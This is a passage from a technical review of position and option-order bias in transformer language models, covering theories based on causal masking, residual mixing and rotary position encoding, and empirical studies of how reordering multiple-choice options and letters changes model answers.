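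For long texts and an arbitrary share α taken from attention, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 the end. Apart from a spike at exactly *x* = 1, the influence after *H* layers is

$$\rho(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\,\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first term is constant and every later term falls as *x* grows, so an earlier option always has more influence than a later one. The spike is at the readout token, so the right arm of this U doesn't increase option D's influence.

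This also removes most of the apparent conflict with the toy experiments. Wu and colleagues tested whether a network is biased towards the last item in a list. The last token in their sequences is the query, which is not one of the candidates.

To check the formula, Chowdhury took a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and measured how strongly small changes in each of 2,048 input vectors affect the last token's final state. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Without RoPE, the profile was nearly the same, and the correlation was again 0.99. Random queries and keys point in all directions equally often, so rotating them doesn't change the distribution of their matches. Untrained GPT-2 models showed the same U-shaped profile.

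A pretrained Qwen2 of the same size kept the U but deepened it, with the ratio between the peak and the lowest point rising from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after. Training also added sharp spikes at the boundaries between documents and widened the right arm to the last 10–15% of the text. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that is 200 to 300 tokens, enough to hold a whole list of options, so later options might gain. In the 27-token planet question, the right arm would cover little more than "Answer:". Chowdhury doesn't claim that this sensitivity measures how well a model retrieves information.

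### How well the theory fits trained models

A fixed half-and-half mixture only postpones the collapse onto the first token. In the three-token example, Jupiter's share is 32% after two layers but 99.8% after 24. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, therefore let the mixture vary. In layer *t*, a share $\lambda_t$ comes from attention and the rest from the token's old state:

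$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}.$$

They prove, under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, that as the number of layers grows without limit, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is finite. If the sum is infinite, as with any fixed positive λ, the first token dominates. At finite depth, they separate three effects: the mask shifts influence towards the start, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end.

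They estimated λ for each layer of ten pretrained models by comparing the size of attention's output with the size of the state it is added to. They then predicted how much each token in a 256-token text influences the next prediction, and compared the results with influence measured from gradients. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mean discrepancy was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with half-and-half mixing and 0.09 with the measured λ.

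The predictions for the ALiBi models used only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured λ, not the content of the texts. This is strong evidence that architecture shapes the average profile. The RoPE predictions are less purely architectural because they also use attention patterns averaged from the trained model. In a separate test, the researchers strengthened or weakened attention's contribution in six models, and the theory predicted the direction of the shift in all 24 comparisons.

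Chowdhury calls an earlier version of this argument partly circular because it takes λ from trained models, and so can't show what the architecture does by itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's constant mixing still collapses in a deep enough network. For option order, it matters that λ is learned, because two models with the same mask and positional encoding can have different profiles if training gave their attention layers different strengths.

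Huan and Yuan argued in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (July 2026) that no such profile is inevitable. They work backwards through the network to find how much the loss (the training error) would change if one input vector changed slightly. The mask gives early tokens more routes to later outputs, and residual connections pass sensitivity back unchanged, but neither guarantees an advantage.

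The counterexamples are simple. If the value matrix is zero, attention adds nothing, so the mask can't favour the start. If a network just copies its input and its loss covers all positions equally, the residual connections can't favour the end.

In another counterexample, two channels with U-shaped strength combine to favour the middle. Suppose one channel contributes 1, ½ and 1 at the beginning, middle and end, and another contributes −1, ½ and −1. Squaring these numbers gives each channel the same U-shaped strength of 1, ¼ and 1. But the contributions add up to 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle has an effect. The earlier theories can't represent this cancellation because they multiply attention shares, which are never negative. It can occur in a trained model because value vectors can point in opposite directions.

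### From long texts to four options

The discrepancy of 0.09 that Herasimchyk and colleagues report is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. In a 256-token text, this is about 23 tokens, whereas the whole list of planets, from the letter A to "Neptune", spans 15 tokens. A theory can therefore describe the influence profile of a text very well at this resolution without predicting which of four neighbouring options has the most influence.

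Both ends of the U also fall largely outside the list. The left peak is on the first token of the prompt, and the spike at the right is on the readout token. The options lie in between, so what matters is how steep the profile is where they stand. Chowdhury's model of an untrained network gives exact numbers for this. The table shows Jupiter's influence divided by Neptune's when Jupiter comes first and Neptune last, with half-and-half mixing:

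| Number of layers | Planet question alone | Same question after 1,000 tokens of solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.006 |
| 24 | about 50 | 1.14 |

The first option leads in every cell, but the size of the lead ranges from less than 1% to a factor of 50. Text in front of the question shrinks the lead, because both options are then at nearly the same relative position. The factor of 50 is a ratio of two tiny contributions. In that cell, Jupiter supplies only about a thousandth of one percent of the readout token's state, and nearly all the rest comes from the first word of the question. A model with this pattern couldn't answer anything, so training must change the pattern before option order can matter as it does in practice.

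The direction can change too. In a 24-layer network with a distance penalty of 0.5, equal content scores and enough text before the list, information travels about 18 tokens on average to reach the readout token if attention supplies half of each update. Jupiter, 15 tokens back, then has more influence than Neptune, 3 tokens back. If attention supplies a tenth, the average is under 4 tokens, and Neptune has more influence. The mask and the penalty are the same in both cases, and only λ, which training determines, differs.

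Having more influence can make an option less likely to be chosen. If the state of "Jupiter" contains strong evidence that Jupiter is the wrong answer, giving that state a larger share of the readout token's mixture lowers Jupiter's score. In the earlier worked example, more influence always improved an option's chances because each option's state raised its own score, but a trained network doesn't have to work like that. The theories predict where information carries more weight. This extra weight produces a position bias, meaning a preference for a position regardless of which option is there, only if it helps good and bad options alike.

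Herasimchyk and colleagues leave even the link between influence and retrieval accuracy to future work. Inferring a preference for option A from these profiles requires further evidence from trained models.

### Whether RoPE favours nearby tokens

Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on RoPE's attention scores that falls as tokens get further apart, but a falling bound doesn't force the scores themselves to fall. Many papers still treat a preference for nearby tokens as a built-in property of RoPE, usually on the basis of this bound. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, concludes from it that attention must decay, so that an image loses influence as the model's answer grows longer. *ID-Align* (2025) notes that the bound is not tight and that the plot usually shown with it assumes queries and keys made up entirely of ones.

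*Round and Round We Go!* plotted how well query and key vectors match as the distance between tokens grows. The match decayed for vectors of ones but not for random vectors. Vectors of ones start out perfectly aligned, so rotation can only make their match worse.

The same study tested whether RoPE is useful because of slow decay. The researchers trained two-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs. Perplexity improved slightly on Wikipedia text, from 4.46 to 4.44, and stayed at 6.44 on a set of instructions. It should have worsened if the models needed that rotation to favour nearby text. Without any positional encoding, perplexity was 4.86 on the Wikipedia text and 6.64 on the instructions. The experiment used contexts of about 8,000 tokens, over which the slowest pairs turn by less than one radian.

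This shows that models can do without the slowest rotation, but attention in trained models may still fall with distance, because nearby words are often the relevant ones and a model can learn to prefer them. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (September 2026) still lists average decay among the effects that RoPE can have. *ID-Align* argues that whether attention falls with distance has to be determined from the queries and keys of trained models, because RoPE also influences what those models learn.

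Decay in the slow pairs can't explain why a model would prefer D to A in a short list, because these pairs barely turn over so few tokens. In a typical head with 64 pairs, the slowest turns by about 0.005 radian over 40 tokens, which changes the match between an aligned query and key by about one part in 100,000. The slowest pair in Llama 3 turns even more slowly. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that it completes a hundredth of a turn over 32,768 tokens, while the fastest completes more than 5,200 turns.

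The fast pairs can separate neighbouring options, but without a steady preference for near or far. The table gives the match between the colon's query and the last token of each planet's name, if query and key are unit vectors that point the same way before rotation:

| Place in the list | Tokens before the colon | Slowest pair (0.0001 radian per token) | Medium pair (0.01) | Fastest pair (1) | Fastest pair if every name had two tokens |
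|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| Second | 11 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Third | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The fastest pair favours the third place when names are one token long and the second place when they are two tokens long. Training sets the starting angle, and a different angle would change both results.

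Wu, Du and Peng show how such fluctuations can overturn a preference based on content. They write the score as a sum of rotating components and prove that, over a long range of distances, the fast components average nearly zero but still vary substantially. If these fast components are large compared with the difference between two keys, a change of distance alone can give the worse match the higher score, but if they are small, the head can barely tell neighbouring positions apart. In long-context tests, rescaling the fast components without retraining raised accuracy on some tasks by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama 3.1 8B.

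Models may make less use of fast pairs where these would do harm. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) reports a controlled experiment and an analysis of three language models, both of which suggest that RoPE discourages heads from using fast-turning dimensions for long-distance attention. But an option a dozen tokens away is not far away, so the heads that carry its content to the readout token may still use some of these dimensions.

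If fast pairs do favour certain places, the effect depends on the format of the list. When every answer is a single token, the distances are the same in each question, and a fast pair could favour the same place throughout a benchmark. When answers vary in length, the favoured place changes from question to question. Reordering the options could then change many answers even though the model has no overall preference for any place.

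## How much option order changes answers in current models

Early measurements found large effects. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave five multiple-choice tests to GPT-4 and to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. They used the answer key to find the orders that helped and hurt each model most. On commonsense questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% in the original order, 71.7% in the worst orders and 94.6% in the best. InstructGPT's score on logic puzzles with three options ranged from about 25% to nearly 99%. Adding solved examples to the prompt made the models only slightly less sensitive to order, and only where it also made them more accurate.

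Newer models are less sensitive to option order, but how much less depends on the measure. In one 2026 study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU varies by 3.6 percentage points as the correct answer moves through the list. In another, an OpenAI product built for choosing among options loses more than half its accuracy on long lists if an answer counts only when it is right in every order tested. Both kinds of result could be true of the same model.

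### Moving the correct answer from A to D

The first figure comes from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), which tested each model on all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. The table gives each model's range, which is its accuracy at the best of the four positions minus its accuracy at the worst, in percentage points. The number after each Qwen3 name is the model's size in billions of parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion.

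| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
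| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A range can't be negative, so chance alone makes it positive on average. With this many questions, 80% accuracy and independent errors at the four positions, chance would produce an average range of about 0.7 points. Most of the numbers in the table are far higher.

The researchers conclude that larger models are steadier. The smallest model is the least steady on average, with a mean range of 20.7 points over the four columns, against 8.2 or less for each of the others. But the larger models include many exceptions. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the range of Qwen3-8B when answering directly. Both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their nominal size may overstate their capacity. But DeepSeek-V4 is more than twice as large as DeepSeek-V3.2 and has five times its range on direct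 answers. In the last column, GPT-5.2 is less steady than every other model, even Qwen3-1.7B.

Solved examples in the prompt can have a bigger effect than model size. They widened the range of Qwen3-1.7B from 15.3 to 56.9 points and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1, while Qwen3-32B became steadier. Each model had the same weights, mask and positional encoding with and without the examples. The paper's explanations conflict. One, in the main text, is that the letters of the correct answers in the examples may be unevenly distributed. But according to the conclusion, enforcing an even distribution may make the bias worse.

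Models generally did best when the correct answer was the first of the four options. In the same study's test with an answer hidden in one of 20 documents, most models showed the familiar U-shape, with higher accuracy when the answer was near the start or end. The four-option lists did not produce this U-shape, which theories of deep networks were meant to explain. The advantage of the first option fits the drift towards early tokens that Wu and colleagues derived, but it could equally come from a preference for the label A.

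Ranges were often much wider outside English. For these tests, the researchers used 1,425 questions per language and told the models to reason step by step:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
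| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

With samples of this size, chance could explain a range of about two points, but not GPT-5.2's 20.8 in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's 29.5 in Arabic. The ranges vary erratically across languages and models. Qwen3-32B's range is slightly narrower in Chinese than in English, but its Arabic range is nearly three times that of the smaller Qwen3-8B. A general weakness in foreign languages probably doesn't explain this, since it would presumably affect the larger model less.

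### Being right in every order

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, used a stricter measure. A decision model is adapted to choose from a supplied list. It reads the question and options once and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. Companies use such models to route documents or pick the next step of a longer task, often with nobody checking the choice. The researchers audited ten of these models: eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, TypeSafe's Jev, and OpenAI's Decisions API.

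For a question with K options, the researchers tested K orders, so that each option appeared in each position once. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all of these orders. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question in this test, the models' worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than their average accuracy. Mammoth 27B was the steadiest, with an average accuracy of 77.3% and a worst-case accuracy of 66.9%. Jev fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and the Decisions API from 56.2% to 35.1%. Larger models tended to be steadier here too, but Mammoth lost only about three percentage points less than d3-nano, a model with 2.2 billion parameters.

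A small example shows how a model can have no range at all and still fail this test completely. Suppose it gets four questions, each with the correct answer at every place in turn:

| | Answer at A | Answer at B | Answer at C | Answer at D | Right every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| Question 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| Question 3 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
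| Question 4 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |

The range is zero because each position causes one error. It grows only if errors are concentrated at the same position across many questions, whereas worst-case accuracy falls with every question that fails at any position. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) states more generally that a model that ignores order can't have a position bias, but a model without an overall position bias can still be sensitive to order.

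Reversing the order of the options can change many of a current model's answers while barely changing its score. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions to 20 models, then reversed the options. GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62, so its score rose by six questions. Another 52 answers changed from one wrong option to another, for a total of 170 changed answers. Jev 1.14 had a net gain of seven correct answers, although 409 of its answers changed.

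The same researchers extended the test to eight orders. The accuracy of an earlier version, Jev 1.13, varied by only 1.5 points across them, but the number of questions it had failed at least once grew from 845 to 1,076. Each option kept its identifier when it moved, so a fixed preference for certain letters could not by itself have changed the model's choice.

Worst-case accuracy can only fall as more orders are tested. On CLINC150, where a model has to work out what a user's request is about, the Decisions API's worst-case accuracy was 2.2% lower than its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% lower with 151. But the first figure is based on 4 orders and the second on 151. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing in each order would get 96% of questions right in all of 4 orders, but only 22% right in all of 151.

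Testing more orders can't explain the whole increase, however. Between 20 and 50 options, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy grew nearly fivefold, from 4.0 to 19.1 points, while the number of orders tested grew by a factor of 2.5. Each additional order can lower worst-case accuracy only through questions the model answered correctly in every earlier order. If the model had been equally sensitive to order at both lengths, the extra tests would therefore have widened the gap by a factor of 2.6 at most. The longer lists themselves probably made the model more sensitive.

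Even with 151 options, any two orders gave different answers on 13.5% of questions, and average accuracy was 85.6%. Someone who sends each request once, with the options in an arbitrary order, can expect average accuracy. The worst case matters when someone else can choose the order, or when one mistake makes a long task fail. Liu and colleagues also tested sequences of choices on websites, counting a task as done only if every step was right. In the worst case, Mammoth's success rate was 88.8% of its average at the first step, but 53.8% by the fifth.

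### Separating order from random variation

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Some systems choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Even at temperature 0, which is meant to always select the most probable token, commercial services are not fully deterministic.

Random variation can look like order sensitivity. Suppose a model guesses at random each time it answers a three-option question. Over the six possible orders, it would be right at least once on about 91% of questions and right every time on about 0.1%. Comparing the best and worst orders for each question would therefore show a very large effect, even though order has no influence on the model's answers.

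The remedy is to send one order several times and count the changes there too. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, did this in a study of 18 models that handle both images and text. They compared six different orders with six repetitions of one order and took the difference:

$$\text{excess from order} = \text{flip rate over six orders} - \text{flip rate over six repeats}.$$

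The control with identical prompts needs as many runs as the reordering test, because six runs turn up more changes than two. On MMLU-Pro, order accounted for about 51–75% of two Gemini models' flip rates at temperature 0, and repeating identical prompts produced the rest. The researchers caution that subtracting the control's flip rate estimates the excess under reordering but can't identify which individual flips order caused. They ran this control only on Gemini models, so the other models' raw flip rates probably include some random variation.

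Jev varies much less between identical requests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used it to repeat political science studies in which a judge compares two texts. When the researchers sent 493 requests a second time, Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the two texts changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, about six times as often as repeating the request did.

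Song and colleagues ran a similar control with eight requests in each condition. Twelve open imitations of Jev chose the same option in all eight repeats on 91.9–100% of questions. But reordering the options made them miss between 23.2% and 64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly, and random variation can explain hardly any of that.

### Uncertainty, accuracy and the ceiling

Reordering the options should change a model's answer more often when the model is uncertain, because it then only slightly prefers one option over the others. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found several signs of this. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst orders grew with its error rate. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the questions themselves had options that were hard to choose between. For example, a question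 about what most items in shops are even when on sale had both "overpriced" and "expensive" among its options.

They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The models answered yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might answer yes just as often for questions where option order never changes its answer. They found stronger evidence by removing every option except the two that the model ranked highest. GPT-4's accuracy on the commonsense questions stayed at 84%, so the unlikely options had contributed little to its errors.

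In the study by Paruchuri and colleagues, more capable models tended to change their answers less often when the options were reordered. The flip rate over six orders of the options was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 27% for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters and 79% for one with 0.8 billion. Across all the kinds of reordering they tried, including documents and images, the rank correlation between ability and flip rate was −0.95. They treat this figure as a description of their sample, not a law, because they estimated ability from the same answers that produced the flip rates and many of the 18 models belong to the same few families.

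*Bits or permutations?* reports a similar pattern across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks, in which the flip rate varies with accuracy and uncertainty, while how lopsided the answers are varies with the label prior. This would explain why models of similar accuracy can favour different letters.

Accuracy also limits what an experiment can detect. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested four commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects, using every order of the options, for a total of 24,000 requests. A statistical test detected position bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Below that range, other sources of error obscured any bias. Above it, there were too few errors to show a pattern. For example, a model that gets 98 of 100 questions right makes only two mistakes in each order, too few to reveal a preference among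 four positions.

Tamba concludes that frontier models are above this band on standard MMLU, and that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased". For example, in the audit by Liu and colleagues, Jev averages 91.8% on MMLU and loses only 1.7 points in the worst case, but it averages 81.3% on MMLU-Pro and loses 11.5. Testing it on MMLU alone would have made it look almost insensitive to order. Difficulty isn't the only reason for the gap, because MMLU-Pro questions also have more options and the researchers tested them in more orders.

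Within the detectable band, Tamba found two patterns. Weaker models became steadily less accurate as the correct answer moved from A to D. Other models, in a narrow range of ability, lost accuracy only when the correct answer was at D. A single account of how position works would not easily explain both patterns without some difference in the trained weights.

A more accurate model can still be more sensitive to option order. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU (84.5% against 81.8%) but had a slightly higher flip rate over the cyclic orderings (22.5% against 20.3%). Training for the task also matters. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tested models on geography, ordinary language models gave the same answer in three random orders on 55–57% of samples, while open models trained specifically for decisions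 did so on 66–80%.

### Does written reasoning help?

In the MMLU tests described earlier, telling a model to think step by step usually narrowed its range. With five solved examples, the range of Qwen3-30B fell from 19.8 points to 1.0 when it reasoned first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* also tested the DeepSeek models in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 became even steadier, and DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias to reduce. The researchers describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias.

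The causal mask is one reason to expect this. In the planet question, "Jupiter" at the top of the list can't attend to "Saturn" below it, but a model that reasons in writing can mention Jupiter again after the list. This second "Jupiter" can attend to all four options and to every comparison written so far. The model can also choose "Saturn" first and then find its letter, whereas a direct answer requires it to do both in a single pass through its layers.

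But the original states of the options don't change, and the model uses them to compute every new token. If the order of the list biases the first sentence of the reasoning towards Jupiter, that sentence becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that discusses the options from A to D also reproduces their order in its own text. Reasoning therefore gives a model more chances to either correct or reinforce an early bias.

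*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) examined 13 combinations of model and reasoning method on three benchmarks. In 12 of them, questions with longer reasoning showed more position bias, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. These correlations alone don't prove that longer reasoning causes bias, because hard questions tend to produce both long reasoning and small margins between options, and accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty.

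Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which the researcher cut the reasoning off at various points and let the model continue from there. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the share of continuations that shifted towards an option in a favoured position rose from 16% at early cuts to 32% at late ones. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had an average bias score of only 0.019, but its score was 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

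Smaller models can become more biased by position when they reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly position influenced economic choices in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, and it also rose for Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. For Qwen 3, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the direction of the bias reversed. Reasoning may have helped so little because these questions ask for a preference and have no correct answer.

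Much of the disagreement comes from measuring order sensitivity in different ways. Hanna and Feng found that when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned on MMLU, the spread in its accuracy across option positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81, so its errors were no longer concentrated at particular positions. But its flip rate, the share of questions on which reordering the options changed its answer, only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning also lowered the flip rate, from 20% to 13%, and raised accuracy by seven points.

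The claim that thinking models are nearly immune is based on the range of average accuracy across positions. Individual answers are less stable. When Paruchuri and colleagues let two Gemini models think for longer on MMLU-Pro, up to about 24,000 tokens, accuracy improved but the flip rate stayed between 8% and 12%. On harder medical questions, with passages of evidence reordered instead of options, longer thinking lowered the flip rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41% to 28%.

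### What reordering says about causes

The Qwen3 models all have a causal mask and RoPE, but their ranges for direct answers with five examples vary from 3.4 to 56.9 points. Having these two parts can't explain that difference, which must come from the models' size, their training and how these interact with the prompt. Comparing models doesn't separate these influences, since larger models usually differ from smaller ones in training too.

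A preference for one position across all questions explains only part of the instability. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the two studies had almost equal flip rates, but Jev favoured the second text in one and showed almost no preference in the other. Liu and colleagues found that correcting for a model's average preference for each position barely reduced its order sensitivity, and infer that most of this sensitivity is specific to the question. RoPE's fast-turning pairs could produce this pattern when answers vary in length, but so could learned associations between particular options, and flip rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

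In *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher when the options were in their original order than when the researchers shuffled them. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen the original order in training, or that this order happened to suit its strong position bias.

Some sensitivity to order is also reasonable. In a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng counted 78 with an option such as "all of the above", which changes its meaning when it moves to the top of the list. Such an option was the correct answer to 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was at D. When they left these questions out, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on questions with the answer at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%. The model's apparent weakness on answers in the last position was therefore partly due to these questions.

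A model without a causal mask can still be sensitive to order, which then has to enter through the positional encoding. *Maya a1* (2026) tested Laya, a decision model whose tokens can attend in both directions. When the researchers reordered the options, Laya's English version changed its answer on 19.7% of English questions and on 36.4% of questions in other languages, where its accuracy was close to chance.

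## Experiments that separate the letter from the place

If an experiment keeps the letters fixed and moves only the option texts, a model can have a high flip rate without using the order of the options. For example, a network might read a list as an unordered set of letter-text pairs, score Saturn 0.2 higher than Jupiter, and add 0.5 to the score of whichever text has the letter A. It would choose Jupiter from "A. Jupiter, B. Saturn" and Saturn from "A. Saturn, B. Jupiter", because the two prompts contain different pairs. Printing "B. Saturn" above "A. Jupiter" keeps the pairs from the first prompt, so the network would still choose Jupiter.

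The causal mask does not favour the letter A over the letter D, so a preference for one letter must come from training. This learned label prior could instead explain much of what looks like an effect of order.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

Zheng and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 on 20 models and three benchmarks. To measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the letter of the correct answer, they computed the standard deviation of its accuracy across the letters. This is zero if the model is right equally often whichever letter is correct.

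In one experiment, researchers shuffled the letters so that any letter could appear at any place, as in a list labeled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the spread came from places, shuffling should have reduced it, but for GPT-3.5 on MMLU it fell only from 5.5 percentage points to 5.1. In the other experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option's text directly, and the spread fell to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause is a prior for certain letters, and that position bias exists but is irregular and depends on the model and the task.

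The other models support this less clearly. Averaged over all 20 models, removing the letters roughly halved the spread on MMLU, from about 12.4 points to 6.0. The spread fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for LLaMA 13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA 30B, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama 2 13B. Removing the letters can increase the spread if a model's letter preference and place preference had partly cancelled each other out.

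Removing the letters also changes the task. With letters, the researchers compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Without them, they scored each option's text by the likelihood the open models gave it, adjusted for length. Average accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a commonsense test with five options, fell by seven points. Without letters, a model also no longer has to match its answer to a letter. If an option's place affects that step, removing the letters removes this place effect too, and it is wrongly counted as a letter effect.

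In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku with the letters removed, the options shuffled, both, or neither. Removing only the letters roughly halved the unevenness of the model's choices. Doing both left the least unevenness, but accuracy fell to 23.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Either change alone lowered accuracy by at most three points, so the larger drop seems more likely to come from a fault in the scoring than from a sudden loss of knowledge.

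### Moving letters and places one at a time

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, used a cleaner design that keeps the letters and the way of answering. They compared each original prompt with three reversals, which look like this for the planet question:

| Place | Original | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Jupiter | D. Jupiter | D. Neptune | A. Neptune |
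| Second | B. Saturn | C. Saturn | C. Uranus | B. Uranus |
| Third | C. Uranus | B. Uranus | B. Saturn | C. Saturn |
| Fourth | D. Neptune | A. Neptune | A. Jupiter | D. Jupiter |

Reversing only the letters leaves every text in its place, and reversing only the order leaves every text with its letter. In both cases the letters run from D to A down the page, so that unusual sequence can't explain a difference between the two results. The last column shows the usual kind of reordering test, in which each text changes both letter and place.

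The researchers counted how often the answer changed between the original and each reversal. The table gives their percentages for MMLU and for WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to fill a gap:

| Model | MMLU: letters | MMLU: order | MMLU: both | WinoGrande: letters | WinoGrande: order | WinoGrande: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
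| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5 | 66.4 | 74.5 | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 42.6 | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

Across six benchmarks, the three commercial models were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 cases. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern. These models were all current in 2023. The researchers didn't repeat identical prompts to measure random variation, but it should affect the letter test and the order test about equally, so it can't explain why order mattered more in 17 cases.

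On WinoGrande, Llama 2 7B changed 4.3% of its answers when only the letters were reversed and 96.6% when only the order was. This is close to the 0% and 100% expected of a model that always picks the first word, whatever its letter. Llama 2 13B changed 88.7% and 3.8%, close to the 100% and 0% expected of a model that always picks the same letter. In the usual test, the two models look the same because both change nearly every answer.

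All the Llama 2 models have a causal mask and RoPE, and all scored between 44% and 49% on this test, where guessing gives 50%. When the texts gave them little basis for choosing, the smallest model relied on place and the two larger ones on letters, so their shared architecture can't explain this difference.

The GPT-3.5 results from Zheng and colleagues and Wei and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues almost eliminated the spread by removing the letters, while Wei and colleagues changed 31% of MMLU answers by reversing the order, even though every text kept its letter. The two studies used different versions of the model, but both results could hold even for a single version, because the spread across letters can stay small while many individual answers change. A label prior could therefore be the main cause of the overall lean, while order causes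 many of the individual changes.

### Newer tests of letters and places

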